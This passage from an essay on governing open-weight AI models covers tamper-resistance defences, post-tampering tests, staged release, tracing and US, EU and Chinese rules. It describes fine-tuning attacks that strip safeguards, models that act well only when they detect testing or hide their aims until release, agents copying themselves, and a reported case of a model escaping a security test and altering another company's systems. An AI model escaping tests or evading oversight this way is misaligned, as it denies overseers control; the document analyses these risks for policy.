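A developer can also try to make the finished model hard to alter. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal state is scrambled when the text turns to a dangerous subject. Researchers who propose such defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when others attack them. Those that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

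In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering could not do. Models with both defences resisted attacks best overall, but none withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage. The researchers also tried to teach models false biology by training them on papers that another AI had rewritten with errors. This failed, and often raised the models' scores.

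These methods target people who want harmful help, so they mostly address misuse. Similar methods might keep a careless builder from making a model misaligned by accident. This seems easier than stopping an attacker, because the builder isn't trying to get around the defence. But current methods may not survive ordinary fine-tuning either, since circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia.

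### Testing for the worst case

To learn how much capability others could add, a developer has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names two measures as the most important: curating the training data, and audits in which the testers can alter the model.

Few developers report doing this. Casper and colleagues took the ten most-downloaded organisations that released a model in 2025 and read the documentation for each one's most popular model from that year.

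| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Safety-minded choice of training data | 6 of 10 |
| Training against tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Tests after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing of copies and derivatives | 0 of 10 |

A developer may do more than it writes down, and practice has changed since then, as Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 shows. But the lack of tampering tests is a serious gap, since attackers can tamper with a model once its weights are released.

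Even a good test covers only some of what people might do with a model. Most research has looked at fine-tuning, but merging, quantization and training a second model on the first one's answers can also weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet properly tested tamper-resistant models against these methods. Some developers also forbid outsiders to probe their safeguards or offer them no legal protection for doing so.

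Tests of this kind usually measure what a model could do for a malicious user. A developer could also measure how easily the model becomes misaligned by training copies on bad data from a narrow domain, as Domingues and colleagues did. They found very large differences between models, so a developer with several candidates could publish the one that changed least. This test would reveal little about a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Any test lowers the number of critical attempts only if the developer is willing to hold back a model that fails.

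### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can give selected testers access, then offer the model to paying customers whose identity it has checked, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Until it publishes the weights, it can still withdraw the model.

Casper and colleagues mention a stage that would be especially informative, in which outsiders fine-tune the model through a service on the developer's servers. If the developer did not restrict the training data, it could watch what people make and how their versions behave. This is one of the few ways to learn, before the weights are released, about p, the chance that a derivative fails on its own. It would show careless builders' mistakes as well as misuse. But a determined attacker, or a system that was hiding its aims, could wait for the full release.

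Some technical schemes let outsiders hold part of a model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. The two machines have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and attackers can reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. A developer could instead tie the weights to special hardware, which few users own. It could also publish the weights in an encrypted form that users can run without decrypting. Current tools for this handle models with tens of millions of weights, but the largest open models have tens of thousands of times as many.

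Delay helps most when defenders can use the time. If a new model can exploit a set of flaws, and defenders repair half of the remaining ones every 60 days, two weeks' notice lets them repair 15%. A 143-day head start, as long as the one that followed Mythos Preview, lets them repair 81%. When they have no way to make repairs, as with a new virus, either delay helps only if they start building other defences. For a model that might be misaligned, the value of waiting depends on whether someone who knows what to look for examines it in the meantime.

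### Hosts, chips and tracing

Takedowns by hosts deter casual users but leave copies behind. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks a legal ban could do more. He proposes that the government outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. The ban would apply to platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He grants that some people would still get the weights, just as some still get illegal guns, but he argues that the models would become unattractive to ordinary firms.

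MacCarthy's comparison works for harms that grow with the number of users. It works less well for a harm that a single user could cause, because a ban that stops 99% of people still leaves the most determined. Cloud companies are a stronger point of control than hosts for the largest models, which most people can run only on rented chips. These are also the models most likely to be near the critical threshold. This control weakens as models that run on cheap hardware catch up, and it requires cloud companies to know what their customers run.

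Control over chips is one of the few measures that could stop a misaligned system after release. A cloud company can switch off an agent that is misbehaving on its machines, whatever the user intended, if it notices and the agent hasn't copied itself elsewhere. Limits on an agent's actions work similarly. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face as arguing that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and its isolation from other computers. These limits help a careful downstream builder, but with open weights the builder chooses them, so a malicious one can leave them out.

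Tracing would help people find the systems affected by a flaw in a parent model. In their November report on Chinese models, the chairmen of two US House committees compared AI with the Huawei equipment that American phone networks had to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a model is harder to locate than a radio on a tower because people can download it, rename it and build it into other products.

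Tracing tools are still weak. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, but quantization, merging or fine-tuning can make it undetectable. With current methods, charting the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of weight comparisons. Investigators sometimes identify a model by other means. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks around the end of September used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

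Tracing a model's derivatives could reduce the harm from a shared flaw, whether a security hole or a hidden bad tendency, if users then replaced the affected models, but tracing alone prevents no attempts. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who withdraws a harmful model should offer a safer replacement, so that the old one goes out of use sooner. Users who wanted the harmful behaviour would still keep the old model.

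### What the rules require

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published advice on open weights that President Biden had requested. It examined how much risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, keep testing whether the risks were growing, and be ready to act. The Trump administration went further in favour of openness, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish models.

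In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American media, the framework that followed in August covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities. Developers submit these models voluntarily, at least formally. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government might review one later if its capabilities jumped. As Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, and exactly which models it covered remained unclear.

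Exempting open-weight models from review is nearly the opposite of what irreversibility would suggest, since a developer can withdraw a closed model if reviewers miss a danger but can't recall published weights. In MacCarthy's example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and that decision alone would exempt it from review. The one reasonable defence of the exemption is that closed models reach new abilities first, so testing them shows what open models will probably do some months later. But those tests only inform the government about the abilities of open models in general, not the flaws of a particular one.

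The government can act quickly on a closed model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A similar letter could not have switched off an open model. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights, but only at certain chokepoints.

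According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, officials have discussed sanctions and liability for hosts of Chinese models, but by mid-October there were only limits on government purchases, with no ban and no new trade restrictions over the alleged copying of American models. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to a company but doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairmen's report of 20 November recommends building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and setting durable rules. These are recommendations, so in early December an American developer could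 apparently still publish weights without federal review.

The European Union has the most demanding rules on paper. Its AI Act applies to anyone who makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, even free of charge. Developers of genuinely open models are exempt from supplying most of the technical documentation required of other developers. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control among the risks to assess, so the EU's approach covers misalignment as well as misuse. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

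Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties, but only for the modification. As a guide, the Commission uses a threshold of one third of the computing used in the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is about $33 million. Removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had a budget of $1 million or more. The rule therefore applies only to people who nearly rebuild a model, which excludes almost everyone who changes its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concluded that existing governance was not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards others can remove.

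China regulates AI services more than published weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration. These rules do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public in China, and they do not require tests of what a model could do after tampering. The government encourages openness. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but also says that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committee wants American firms to stop depending on Chinese AI, which may bias its account of China's motives.

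### The case for openness

Every restriction on open weights leaves more power with the companies that keep theirs closed. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts the most powerful systems should be in the hands of a few companies. Casper and colleagues also write that some models might concentrate large amounts of power if their developers kept them closed. A company that keeps its weights closed could also make a critical attempt that outsiders had no chance to examine.

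Independent researchers need open weights in practice. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer security at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Defenders may need open models too, as Hugging Face did in July. The UK AI Security Institute calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", although much of its work is about their risks.

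Advocates also argue that publishing a model adds little risk if a similar one is already public. This is often right for misuse, since a criminal who has one good hacking model gains little from a second. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because two models with equal abilities can differ greatly in how they react to retraining. Suppose 100 builders each make a critical derivative of a public model, and each derivative has a 0.01% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is about 1%. If the same builders switch to an equally capable new model whose derivatives each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 63%, even though a test of abilities alone would show no marginal risk in the new release.

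The best-known advocate of openness in 2026 was Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In July he argued that open models were essential to adopting AI safely, and warned with other technology leaders that restrictions could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) also explains that Nvidia benefits from open models because they are cheaper to use, which leaves customers more money for hardware. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), reported that Nvidia had been expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. That would have given the main host of open models an owner that profits from their spread. Huang resigned in November, and one unnamed industry figure told the newspaper that open models would progress more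 slowly without their greatest financial backer.

Dario Amodei has the opposite interest, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and free competitors put pressure on its prices. But the mandatory tests he wants for capable models, open or closed, would apply to Anthropic too. They would probably still burden an open developer more, since a closed one can add safeguards on its servers after a bad result. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying for tighter controls. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, like Nvidia, opposed a general ban. The practical dispute is therefore more about tests and conditions than about a ban.

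OpenAI's Dean Ball also complains that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, anyone worried about critical attempts could count the slowdown in favour of openness, since the first systems to cross the threshold would arrive later.

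### If others release anyway

Stoica also doubts that American restraint would achieve much, because attackers could get comparable models elsewhere. Just Security published a similar argument that ending American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

Raschka's measurements from 3 December allow a rough test of Stoica's argument. The best open model was Chinese, and it was 84 days closer to the closed frontier than the best American one. The best open model would have been just as good if American developers had stopped publishing weights, but up to 84 days further behind if Chinese developers had stopped. That gap would perhaps have grown later, since most large American releases of 2026 build on Chinese models. So for the most capable open models, Stoica is right about American releases, but the argument doesn't excuse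 the country that is ahead, because a developer whose model would be the best available can't say that others have already released something equal.

Holding back closed models has had more effect. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders months to work, even though a Chinese company eventually published something similar. American companies may also be able to slow Chinese releases. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress comes from training on the answers of American models, which companies can try to prevent. According to Zhou, Anthropic added protections against this in October. It is unknown how much they will slow anyone, and both the committee and Anthropic have reasons to stress the copying.

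MacCarthy proposes cooperation to address the problem of other countries. The United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scams, and he thinks they could do the same on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. He would make safety tests a condition of access to the American market for all models, open or closed, and thinks exempting open ones gives up bargaining power.

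An agreement to leave dangerous virology out of training data might be a realistic place to start. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this would place little burden on developers, and neither government gains from a pandemic. Compliance would also be easier to check with open models than with closed ones, because each side could download the other's models, fine-tune them and test them for dangerous virology knowledge. These checks would have to happen before publication to prevent anything, so developers would need to give foreign testers the weights early. An agreement on misalignment would be much harder to write, since nobody yet has a test that reliably detects it.
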